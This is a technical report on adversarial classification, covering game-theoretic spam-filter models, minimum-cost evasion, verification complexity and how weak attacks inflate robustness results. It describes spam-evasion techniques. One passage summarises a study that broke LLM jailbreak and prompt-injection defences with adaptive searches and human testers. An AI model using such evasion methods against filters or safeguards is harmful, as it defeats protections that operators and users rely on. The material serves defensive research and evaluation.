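# Four open problems in adversarial classification: sub-optimal strategies, incomplete information, multiple adversaries and false attacks

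## The game between a classifier and an attacker, and what it assumes

Adversarial classification is the problem of telling malicious data from benign data when someone alters the data in response to the classifier. In the usual example, an email provider (the defender) runs a spam filter, a classifier that labels each incoming message as spam or legitimate. A spammer (the attacker) rewrites blocked messages until they get through, the provider retrains the filter on the new messages, and the spammer rewrites again. Intrusion detection, credit card fraud detection and web search have the same structure, since intruders, fraudsters and website owners all have reasons to study the system they face and adjust to it.

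By convention, the malicious class is positive, written +, and the benign class is negative, written −. A false negative is a malicious item that the classifier labels benign, and a false positive is a benign item that it labels malicious. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A spam message in the inbox is a nuisance, but a legitimate message in the spam folder may mean losing a contract, so a provider will accept many false negatives to avoid one false positive.

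Traditional spam filters score a message by its words. *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli's history of the field, describes how spammers tried to get past these filters by misspelling "bad" words, those common in spam and rare elsewhere, and adding "good" words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 spammers moved their text into attached images. Providers responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. Attackers still pad messages with good words. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports that the security company had detected more than a million phishing emails since April in one campaign, which hid harmless-looking text where filters read it but recipients do not see it. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes the same practice, which it calls hidden text salting, as widespread in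 malicious email.

Padding a message in this way is evasion, in which the attacker alters a malicious item so that a trained classifier labels it benign. In poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the defender's training data, for instance by inserting examples or flipping labels. Both terms are now standard, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

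Frequent retraining and other methods for learning from data that drift over time fall short against an attacker, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explain in *Adversarial Classification*. These methods allow the data to change with time but not in response to the classifier, whereas a spammer's next message depends on today's filter. Because each side's best choice depends on the other's, game theory is a natural way to model the problem.

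### Terms from game theory

A game has players, actions open to each, and utilities, which are numbers for how good each combination of actions is for each player. A best response is the action with the highest expected utility against the other player's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own action. For example, a spam filter and a way of writing spam would be in equilibrium if neither the email provider nor the spammer could do better while the other's choice stayed the same.

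Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, name four conditions for an equilibrium to be worth playing: both players move at the same time, both know each other's costs and options, both act rationally, and exactly one equilibrium exists. If there are two equilibria and each player picks a different one, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both. The same is true if the email provider plays the equilibrium but the spammer, through error or ignorance, does not.

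Simultaneous moves also describe many real cases poorly, because a spammer can send test messages through a filter before launching a campaign. A Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower sees that choice and responds, fits these cases better. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the filter the leader and the spammer the follower. This is a cautious choice, since it assumes the spammer has full knowledge of the filter, although providers do not publicly document their filters.

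A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. The safe strategy is then minimax, which minimises the worst damage the opponent can do. Brückner and his co-authors consider the zero-sum assumption too pessimistic for spam and fraud. A fraudster wants to take money from stolen accounts, not to make the provider's filter perform as badly as possible.

### The model of 2004

Biggio and Roli date the field of adversarial machine learning to the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. In the paper's model, each item is a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ); for an email, a feature might record whether a certain word occurs. The attacker applies a transformation A to x, and the classifier C assigns a class to the result, x' = A(x).

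The defender's utility U_C(a, b) is the value of assigning class a to an item whose true class is b. Correct answers have positive utility and errors negative. The attacker's utility U_A(a, b) is positive when a malicious item passes as benign and typically negative when the classifier catches it. Benign items bring the attacker nothing, whatever the classifier does with them. Altering an item costs the attacker W(x, x'), the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. For a spammer this cost includes lost persuasiveness: a sales pitch with every selling word removed reaches the inbox and sells nothing. Each player maximises an average over all items:

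Defender: the sum over (x, y) of P(x, y) × [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − the cost of measuring the features used]

Attacker: the sum over (x, y) of P(x, y) × [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

This game is not zero-sum. A false positive hurts the defender without affecting the attacker, and no one receives what the attacker spends on W.

In the special case where every change either has a cost of one or is impossible, Dalvi and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists and that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of items. They give up on equilibria beyond that case, partly because of the computation required. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible items and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible classifiers, or more than four billion classifiers for just five features. The best general algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions. They also object that an equilibrium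 assumes the opponent plays optimally, which they call "highly unrealistic" here. Brückner and colleagues later found conditions for a unique equilibrium, but in a different model with smooth convex costs and a spammer who moves simultaneously with the filter.

Dalvi and colleagues analyse a sequence of moves rather than an equilibrium. The defender trains a classifier as if no attacker existed, the attacker plays a best response to that classifier, and the defender then plays a best response to the attack.

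### The attacker's move

The initial classifier is naive Bayes, at the time the standard method for spam. It treats features as independent of each other within each class, so that the probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its features. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + the sum over i of log [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)]

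Each term in the last sum is the log-odds of one feature. A word such as "free" adds a positive amount to the score and pushes the message towards spam, while a word from ordinary correspondence adds a negative amount. The classifier marks the message as malicious when doing so has the higher expected utility, which happens when

P(+|x) / P(−|x) > [U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)] / [U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)].

If a correct answer is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a false positive −10, the right-hand side is 11/2 = 5.5, so the probability of spam must exceed about 85% before the filter marks a message as spam. This threshold rises to 98% with a false-positive penalty of 100, and to 99.8% with a penalty of 1,000.

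Let gap(x) be the score of the message minus the logarithm of this threshold. The classifier marks x as malicious exactly when gap(x) > 0, so the gap is the amount of log-odds the attacker has to remove. The minimum cost camouflage, MCC(x), is the lowest-cost alteration of x that brings the gap to 0 or below. Suppose a message has a gap of 3.0 and the spammer can only add words, at a cost of 1 each. If the best available words lower the score by 1.4, 0.9 and 0.8, the spammer needs all three, because the first two remove only 2.3 and all three remove 3.1. The camouflage therefore costs 3. When costs are equal, adding the most effective words first is enough to find the MCC, but computing it exactly is NP-hard in general.

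Whether the spammer bothers depends on the gain from success, ΔU_A = U_A(−,+) − U_A(+,+), the difference between getting a malicious item through and having it caught. The attacker's rule is therefore:

- A(x) = MCC(x), if naive Bayes marks x as malicious and W(x, MCC(x)) < ΔU_A;
- A(x) = x, otherwise.

The attacker leaves a message unchanged if it already passes the filter or if disguising it would cost more than the attacker could gain from getting it through. In the second case, the filter catches the message.

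### The defender's reply

An attack of this kind changes only one of the probabilities that naive Bayes uses. Spam is as frequent as before, so P(+) and P(−) stay put, and so does P(x'|−), because nobody alters benign mail. What changes is the probability of seeing a particular message x' given that it is spam. The defender who knows the attacker's rule can compute the new value by asking which original messages the attacker would have turned into x':

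P_A(x'|+) = the sum of P(x|+) over all x for which A(x) = x'.

The sum includes x' itself if the attacker would leave it alone. The defender then chooses the class with the higher expected utility, and marks x' as malicious when

U_C(+,+) P(+) P_A(x'|+) + U_C(+,−) P(−) P(x'|−) > U_C(−,+) P(+) P_A(x'|+) + U_C(−,−) P(−) P(x'|−).

(The pseudocode printed in the paper has U_C(−,+) in the second term, where the paper's own expected-utility formula gives U_C(+,−). Taken literally, the printed version would ignore the penalty for false positives.)

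The defender cannot check every possible original message, so Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search. If x' is the cheapest disguise of some x, undoing any one change must push the message back over the threshold, because the attacker would not have paid for an unnecessary change. The defender can therefore start from x', undo single changes, and keep only those that change the classification. Adding up the probabilities of these near neighbours gives a lower bound on the contribution from disguised messages, and in the experiments this bound was good enough for classification.

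The formula treats a message just under the old threshold as suspicious, because many spam messages would end up there after the cheapest disguise. It treats a message as innocent if plain naive Bayes would mark it as spam but a spammer could have disguised it at an acceptable cost. No rational spammer would have sent that message undisguised, so P_A(x'|+) is zero. Dalvi and colleagues say this second effect is why the attacker's manipulations can reduce false positives.

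### The spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. In each of three simulated attacks, the spammer earned 20 for each spam message that got through and nothing otherwise. In "add words", the spammer could add any word not already in the message at a cost of 1, which Dalvi and colleagues said allowed up to 20 added words per message. In "add length", each added character cost 0.1, which allowed up to 200 characters. In "synonyms", the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each.

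Each cell in the table gives false negatives (out of 481), then false positives (out of 2,412).

| Attack | Classifier | False-positive penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Naive Bayes | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Add words | Naive Bayes | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Add words | Adversary-aware | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Add length | Naive Bayes | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
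| Add length | Adversary-aware | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Synonyms | Adversary-aware | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

With a false-positive penalty of 10, plain naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer could add words. Under the same attack, the adversary-aware classifier missed 93 and produced no false positives. The average utility per message under attack was about 0.66 for the plain filter and 0.94 for the aware one, where 1 is a perfect score. Synonym attacks hurt the plain filter less, but the aware classifier recovered less of the loss and missed 164 messages. On a second collection, in which more than half of the messages were spam, the attacks pushed the average utility of plain naive Bayes below zero.

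These results are impressive, but they come from a best case. The simulated spammer used exactly the strategy, costs and gains that were built into the aware classifier. It also acted as if the filter were still plain naive Bayes, so it disguised its messages just enough to beat naive Bayes rather than the aware classifier that had replaced it.

The formula implies that a spammer can get messages through by departing from the optimal strategy. One way is to send the original messages undisguised. The spammer could have disguised, at an acceptable cost, every one of the 387 messages that plain naive Bayes caught before the attack, so the aware classifier sets P_A(x'|+) to zero for the undisguised versions and would let them pass. Another way is to keep adding good words until removing any single word no longer tips the message back over the threshold. The result is not the lowest-cost disguise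 for any original, so no disguised originals enter the sum, and the aware classifier passes the message just as naive Bayes would. Dalvi and colleagues did not test either case, but both follow from their definitions and make the assumption of an exactly optimal attacker look much less harmless than it does in the table.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for further rounds with the add-words attack. After each round, the simulated spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the current classifier's decisions and attacked that model, and the defender adapted in turn. The aware classifier beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled, and the defender's utility alternated between two values. Once spammers use good words heavily, the words appear in so much spam that they no longer count as signs of legitimate mail in the next model. The spammer then drops them, they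 become rare in spam again, and they count as good words in the model after that, so the spammer can reuse them.

### Strategic classification

Related work applies much the same mathematics to people who need not be malicious. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread. In their model, a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" may alter his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he alters them only if the cost is below 2. The attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' model follows the same rule with different numbers.

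Strategic classification and the spam model differ in who moves and what they want. In strategic classification everyone wants the same favourable label, including applicants who deserve it, and the Jury benefits when a good student gets in. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) states that the behaviour harms the learner only on truly negative cases. In the spam model only the malicious side moves, and every success of the attacker is an error of the defender. The word "adversarial" also has a broader use. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) reserves it for the case where each data point wants the opposite of its true label, and Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, define an adversary as someone who gains from any error, unlike a strategic opponent, who has goals of their own. By that standard the spammer of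 2004 is a strategic opponent, because he gains nothing from false positives. Hardt and colleagues distinguish their work from the 2004 model by describing early work of this kind as zero-sum, but the utilities in the 2004 model are not zero-sum.

Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), goes further and argues that most of the supposed differences are matters of convention about the cost function. He grants that strategic classification has two questions of its own, neither of which makes much sense for spam. One is what happens when places are scarce, so that one applicant's success depends on everyone else's features. The other is how to design a rule that gives people no reason to misreport.

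### What the model assumes, and the four problems

Dalvi and colleagues state five assumptions. Both players know all the relevant parameters, including the trained classifier and each other's utilities and costs. The attacker believes that the defender is unaware of any attack. The defender believes that the attacker plays the optimal strategy. The training data are clean. Finally, changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through an intermediate value. The definition of the game also assumes that there is only one attacker and that nobody alters benign items.

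The paper ends with a list of future work, including equilibria, repeated play, other classifiers and the role of human experts. Four other items on the list each remove one of the assumptions above, and this report covers the later history of those four problems.

**Sub-optimal strategies.** A player may fail to play a best response because finding it takes too much computation, or a real attacker may just act sub-optimally. Both cases are listed under approximately optimal strategies. In either case, the defender can no longer treat A(x) as the known solution of an optimisation problem. The spam formula shows that a defence tuned to the optimal attack can fail against a sub-optimal one.

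**Incomplete information.** The players may not know each other's parameters, and the attacker may not know the form of the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues concede that full mutual knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called the attacker's perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic only a year later, and Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, direct the same criticism at common knowledge, the game theorist's term for what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. Their reformulation makes plain how much work the assumption does. They weight each possible original x in the defender's sum by the probability that the attacker would turn it into x':

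P_A(x'|+) = the sum over x of P(attacker turns x into x' | x, +) × P(x|+).

If the defender knows everything about the attacker, each of these weights is 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to the 2004 version. Otherwise the defender has to estimate the weights, allowing for both the attacker's mistakes and the defender's own ignorance. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an attacker who misunderstands the filter will send messages that look like blunders to anyone who knows it.

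**Multiple adversaries.** A mail provider faces many spammers with different products, budgets and skills, but the model has a single transformation A with a single cost function. Dalvi and colleagues describe the extension to several attackers as natural but non-trivial. Later work often avoided the question. Brückner and colleagues, for example, merge all senders of email, honest and abusive, into one "amalgamated" player and say that they leave aside competition among senders. Merging hides how attackers affect one another. When one group's campaign leads the provider to retrain its filter, every other group faces the new filter too.

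**False attacks.** The list of variants includes attackers who produce benign items as well as malicious ones, and attackers who deliberately try to cause false positives. The attacker in the 2004 model has no motive for this, because U_A(+,−) is zero. If that entry is positive, as it would be for someone who wants a competitor's newsletters in the spam folder, P(x'|−) is no longer fixed and the defender can't estimate it from the old data. If the attacker can also tamper with the training data, the defender can no longer assume a clean training set or the initial classifier from which the calculation starts.

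## When the best attack is too costly to compute

In the 2004 model, the attacker finds the minimum-cost disguise for every message, and the defender predicts those disguises. A player without enough computing power for this has to settle for less than a best response. Finding one minimum-cost disguise is hard in theory but usually quick in practice when the filter is naive Bayes. Finding an equilibrium of the whole game is infeasible with more than a few features. The defender's reply is harder to compute than the attack because the defender also has to solve the attacker's problem.

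### The cheapest disguise as a knapsack problem

Call the amount by which a change lowers a message's score its gain. Changing feature i from its present value xᵢ to a new value v has

gain(i, v) = log-odds of xᵢ − log-odds of v.

Let δ(i, v) be 1 if the attacker makes this change and 0 otherwise. Dalvi and colleagues write the search for the minimum cost camouflage as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers:

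minimise the sum over i and v of Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) × δ(i, v),

subject to: the sum over i and v of gain(i, v) × δ(i, v) ≥ gap(x),

and, for each feature i: the sum over v of δ(i, v) ≤ 1.

The first line is the total cost of the changes. The second requires the changes to close the gap, and the third stops the attacker from giving one feature two values at once.

This program is at least as hard as the 0-1 knapsack problem, in which a hiker packs the most valuable set of whole items that a knapsack can carry. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. The two problems are connected through the items the hiker leaves at home. Suppose there are three items: a weighs 5 kg and is worth 4, while b and c each weigh 3 kg and are each worth 3. The total is 11 kg and the knapsack holds 5 kg, so the hiker has to leave at least 6 kg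 behind and wants to lose as little value as possible.

Suppose a message has a gap of 6 and one yes-or-no feature per item. Changing a feature lowers the score by the item's weight, at a cost equal to the item's value. The minimum cost camouflage changes exactly the features whose items the hiker should leave behind. A method that always found this camouflage quickly could therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly too.

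### FindMCC

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and knapsack problems are among the mildest of the NP-hard problems. Dalvi and colleagues solve theirs by dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. They first round the log-odds to whole numbers of some small unit. Their procedure FindMCC(i, w) then returns the lowest cost of reducing the score by w using only the first i features:

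- If w ≤ 0, the cost is 0, because the score is already low enough.
- If w > 0 and i = 0, the cost is infinite, because no features remain.
- Otherwise, the cost is the minimum, over all values v of feature i that do not raise the score, of Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) + FindMCC(i − 1, w − gain(i, v)).

The values v include the current value, which has zero cost and zero gain. The procedure also keeps a list of the chosen changes. FindMCC(n, gap(x)) gives the answer for the whole message.

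For the three changes above, the stored costs are as follows.

| Changes available | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | impossible |
| a, b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| a, b, c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The bottom right cell contains the lower cost of two options. Without c, the attacker needs a and b, at a cost of 7. With c, which costs 3, the attacker still has to lower the score by 3, and the row above shows that this costs another 3. The lowest-cost disguise is therefore b and c, at a cost of 6.

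The running time is at most proportional to W times the total number of feature values, where W is the gap in rounded units. Dalvi and colleagues call this pseudo-linear because it depends on the size of W rather than its number of digits. If the attacker measures log-odds ten times more finely, W becomes ten times as large and the computation takes ten times as long. The procedure can therefore be fast for typical messages even though the problem is NP-hard.

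Two pruning rules save further time. First, the attacker can give up on a message without running FindMCC if the highest ratio of gain to cost among the available changes is below gap(x)/ΔU_A. For example, if the best change lowers the score by 1.4 per unit of cost and success is worth 20, the attacker can lower the score by at most 28 before the cost exceeds the benefit, so it can skip a message with a gap of 30. Second, when features have many possible values but costs take only a few levels, the attacker needs to consider only the change with the largest gain at each cost level for each feature.

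In the spam experiments, the attacker's calculation was fast enough for someone designing a spam campaign. It took less than 5 milliseconds per message on average when adding words or replacing words with synonyms, and about 500 milliseconds when the cost depended on the length of the added words. In the slower case, messages with log-odds above 50 took the longest.

### A greedy attacker and approximate optimality

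An attacker short on time might skip the table and rank changes by gain per unit of cost. In the example, a ranks first with 5/4 = 1.25, ahead of b and c with 1 each. After a, the score still has to fall by 1, so the attacker adds b, for a total cost of 7. Together a and b lower the score by 8, which is 2 more than necessary.

Suppose evasion is worth 6.5. The optimal attacker finds a disguise that costs 6, uses it and gains 0.5. The greedy attacker finds only one that costs 7, so it sends the item undisguised. Plain naive Bayes catches the undisguised item, but the adversary-aware classifier of 2004 lets it pass because its formula rules out undisguised malicious items whenever a disguise would be worthwhile.

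In the add-words experiment, by contrast, greedy choice is optimal because every word has the same cost of 1. If adding the three most effective words doesn't fool the classifier, no other set of three will.

Lowd and Meek define an attack as optimal within a factor k if it gets through and costs at most k times the minimum. The greedy attack above has k = 7/6, or about 1.17. Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker who can only send test messages can still achieve k = 2 against a linear filter with yes-or-no features, provided every feature costs the same to change.

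A defender who knows the factor can identify the items on which the attacker's behaviour is uncertain. Suppose success is worth 20 and the attacker always finds a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum. The attacker will then disguise every item whose minimum disguise cost is below 10 and no item whose minimum is above 20. Its behaviour is uncertain only for items in between.

Ranking changes by gain per cost has no such factor. Add a change d to the example that lowers the score by 60 at a cost of 40. Its ratio of 1.5 is the highest, so the greedy attacker chooses d alone, at a cost of 40 instead of 6. Scaling up d's gain and cost together makes the result arbitrarily bad. An attacker can avoid this particular trap by counting each gain only up to the size of the gap, and FindMCC avoids it altogether. Lack of computing power is therefore a poor reason to expect bad attacks against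 naive Bayes.

### Too many strategies for an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium is harder, because a strategy is a complete plan for every possible item. With n features there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ classifiers, so adding one feature doubles the number of items and squares the number of classifiers. The attacker has even more plans, since each plan specifies a replacement for every item. With five features there are 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, although most would be far too expensive to carry out.

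The number of strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features, and the best general algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium take time exponential in the number of strategies, so finding one takes triply exponential time. Dalvi and colleagues also considered correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. These can be found in time polynomial in the number of strategies, but that is still doubly exponential in the number of features.

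Even the special case that has been solved is of little practical use, because the running time grows with the number of items, and 30 yes-or-no features already produce more than a billion items. The players would also need to know the exact probability of each item.

### The defender's reply

In the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, the defender responds to one known attack instead of computing an equilibrium. The lower bound on the contribution from disguised messages counts only single changes. Dalvi and colleagues add an upper bound that counts every combination of those changes, whether or not the attacker would use it. The defender can stop computing if the lower bound is high enough to make "malicious" the better label, or if the upper bound is too low to do so. In the experiments, the defender's response took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

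The calculation is quick because the attacker is still aiming at plain naive Bayes. A defender who expects attackers to respond to the new classifier faces a much harder problem, which Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, write as follows, with w for the classifier's parameters and f_w for its score:

minimise over w: the sum over benign items of loss(f_w(x), −) + the sum over malicious items of loss(f_w(O(w, x)), +) + a penalty on large parameters.

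Here O(w, x) is what the attacker sends instead of x when facing the classifier w. Because the attacker's choices depend on w, the defender must solve the attack problem again for every malicious item in the training data each time they consider a different w. For yes-or-no features, that problem is NP-hard even with a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature.

Li and Vorobeychik solve the defender's problem exactly for linear classifiers by writing it as one large integer program. The basic version is intractable, so they group similar attackers and add possible attacks to the program step by step. Their second method is approximate. The defender trains a classifier, computes the attacks on it, adds the disguised items to the training data as malicious examples, and retrains until no new attacks appear. If this process converges, the training data contain every attack the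 modelled attackers would choose against the final classifier. The loss on these data is then an upper bound on the loss under attack, and retraining minimises that bound. In experiments on spam and handwritten digits, retraining performed nearly as well as the exact method and could be used on much larger problems.

### Neural networks

The knapsack method works for naive Bayes because each change has the same gain whatever else the message contains. It no longer applies to a neural network, where the effect of one change depends on all the others. Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, whose units output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. Finding an altered input that changes the network's label can then be as hard as finding values that make the formula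 true.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, use this idea to compare the two players. Deciding whether some alteration within a distance ε changes the label of a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Proving that none does, or verification, is coNP-complete. An attacker who finds an alteration can demonstrate it by running the classifier once, whereas a claim of robustness covers every point within ε. Choosing parameters that make the classifier robust around even a single item is harder still. It is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems would probably remain hard for someone who could solve NP problems instantly. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this gap helps explain why new defences keep failing. This is plausible, but their theorems cover only the worst case.

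*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the worst cases for exact verification do not all depend on finely tuned weights. The proof starts from logical formulas with m clauses in which either all clauses can be true together or at least a tenth must fail. It converts each formula into a network whose highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. Because this gap grows with m, small random noise on every weight changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

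Results from practice are more encouraging. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question was whether a network keeps a stated property over a stated range of inputs. On three malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, the program settled all 150 questions, proving the property in 121 cases and finding counterexamples in 29. It did worse on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, where it left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those about one network. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model.

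Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence called Counter-Attack, which leaves the classifier unchanged and runs an attack on each incoming item. If some point within distance ε has a different label, the system flags the item for a slower check, for instance by a person. Distance is symmetric, so if x' is a disguise of x within ε, then x is also within ε of x', and an exact search will find a point with a different label. The adversary-aware filter of 2004 treated messages just under the threshold as suspicious for a similar reason. An attacker can still try to move further than ε, but finding an unflagged disguise there is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard. The defence requires a computationally heavy search for every item and raises false alarms for benign items near the boundary.

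### Searching without a guarantee

When exact methods are too slow, both players use heuristics. Vorobeychik names projected gradient descent (PGD) as a common choice for continuous features and random local search for discrete ones. PGD repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most helps the attacker. If a step takes the input outside the permitted range, PGD moves it back into that range. It can get stuck where no small step helps, even though a better alteration exists elsewhere.

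When a search finds an attack, that attack's cost is an upper bound on the minimum attack cost. A search that finds nothing gives no bound. A lower bound requires a different kind of method. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a verifier can replace the exact problem with a simpler one that takes only polynomial time, but then it sometimes reaches no answer.

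Heuristic attacks can come close to the optimum. Marro and Lombardi ran seven of them on about 4,500 images and compared the smallest successful alteration any of them found for each image with the exact minimum. It was on average 4.1% larger than the minimum for handwritten digits and 2.2% larger for small photographs (an average k of about 1.04 and 1.02). A faster version of the seven attacks did about as well and took eight hours on one desktop computer, while the main study, including the exact solutions, took about 45,000 processor-core hours. However, the networks were tiny, with at most about 80,000 parameters, and the comparison leaves out the 12% to 16% of cases in which the exact solver did not finish, which may well be the ones where heuristics do worst.

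*SoundnessBench* (2024) presents networks trained so that successful alterations exist but standard gradient attacks miss them. It is designed to test verifiers, and it exposed bugs in three well-established ones, including the program that won the 2026 competition. Verifiers can therefore also produce wrong proofs of robustness, though users can at least report and fix the bugs.

### How weak attacks make classifiers look safe

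Suppose a defender tests the three-change item above with the greedy search. The search finds an evasion that costs 7, and since evasion is worth only 6.5, the defender records the item as safe. The real minimum is 6, so evasion is still worthwhile. The weaker search has improved the test result without making the classifier any stronger.

Robust accuracy, the usual measure for neural networks, has the same weakness. It is the share of test items that a classifier still labels correctly after a chosen attack has altered them, so a weaker attack produces a higher figure. Even modest savings in computation can raise it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports accuracies about 0.5% above those on the standard leaderboard after leaving out one of the usual attacks and cutting the number of search steps from 100 to 40. This difference is harmless when comparing models tested under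 the same settings.

Gradient masking causes much larger errors. It hides the directions that a gradient search needs without removing the defence's weakness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this as a failure that makes defences appear strong. Masking can be unintentional. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, even a well-established training method masks gradients under some settings. Also according to the review, when Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

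*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three other re-evaluations that ended in the same way. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Athalye and colleagues defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and all seven had relied on obscured gradients. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they chose from 2018 to 2020. In each case the attackers adapted their search to the defence, which the original tests had not done well enough.

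A weak search also makes training less effective, because a defender who retrains on simulated attacks learns only from the attacks the search finds. Li and Vorobeychik's upper bound then applies to the simulated attacker, but a real attacker with a better search may still evade the classifier.

The same problem affects large language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examines defences against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model do what its developer forbids) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Defences with almost no reported successful attacks on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break once the evaluators tried new attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. Human testers collectively succeeded in all of them, including the 31% that would have looked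 safe if the evaluation had used only the automated search.

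## Attackers who do not choose their best attack

The adversary-aware classifier of 2004 is a best response to one predicted attack. When the attacker does something else, the classifier can perform worse than a filter that ignores attackers altogether. A spammer who pads messages clumsily, or not at all, is therefore not necessarily easier to catch than one who computes the minimum cost camouflage. Some other defences perform at least as well against a weaker attack as against the best possible one.

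### Spam that arrives unaltered

Under the 2004 formula, a spammer never sends a message unaltered if plain naive Bayes would catch it and the spammer could disguise it at an acceptable cost. Such a message also cannot be a disguised version of another one, because every minimum cost camouflage passes naive Bayes. P_A(x'|+), the probability of receiving the message from a spammer, is therefore exactly zero, and the aware filter lets the message through even if it is obviously spam.

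If the simulated spammer in the add-words experiment had sent every message unaltered, the aware filter with a false-positive penalty of 10 would have missed at least 387 of the 481 messages, about four times the 94 that plain naive Bayes missed. The spammer would also have earned more than one who added words, because adding words reduces earnings. Dalvi and colleagues write that a spammer is "unlikely" to send spam unaltered, but their formula assigns it zero probability.

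A small change to the formula repairs much of the damage. Suppose the defender allows for a share q of spammers who send such messages unaltered. Then P_A(x'|+) is q × P(x'|+) instead of zero, and the filter should mark x' as malicious when

gap(x') > ln(1/q).

If one spammer in ten is lazy, the new threshold is 2.3 units of log-odds above the old one, and if one in a hundred is lazy, it is 4.6 units above. The filter can therefore catch blatant spam again even if the defender thinks lazy spammers are rare. However, it will also mark any legitimate message that exceeds the new threshold. The original formula let those messages through because of the zero in it.

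### Quantal response

The share q need not be the same for every message. A spammer is more likely to skip a disguise that barely pays than one that pays well. Quantal response, a standard model of mistakes in game theory, captures this by letting a player choose each action a with probability proportional to exp(λ × utility):

P(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) / the sum over all actions b of exp(λ × U(b)).

The parameter λ measures how reliably the player picks better actions. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1.

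In the knapsack example, the attacker loses at least 6 by disguising an item and gains 6.5 if it evades detection, so the best attack yields a net gain of 0.5, compared with 0 for sending the item unchanged. With λ = 1, the probability of sending it unchanged is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 38%. An optimal attacker would never send it unchanged, so the aware classifier lets all of these unchanged items through. With λ = 10, the probability falls to 0.7%.

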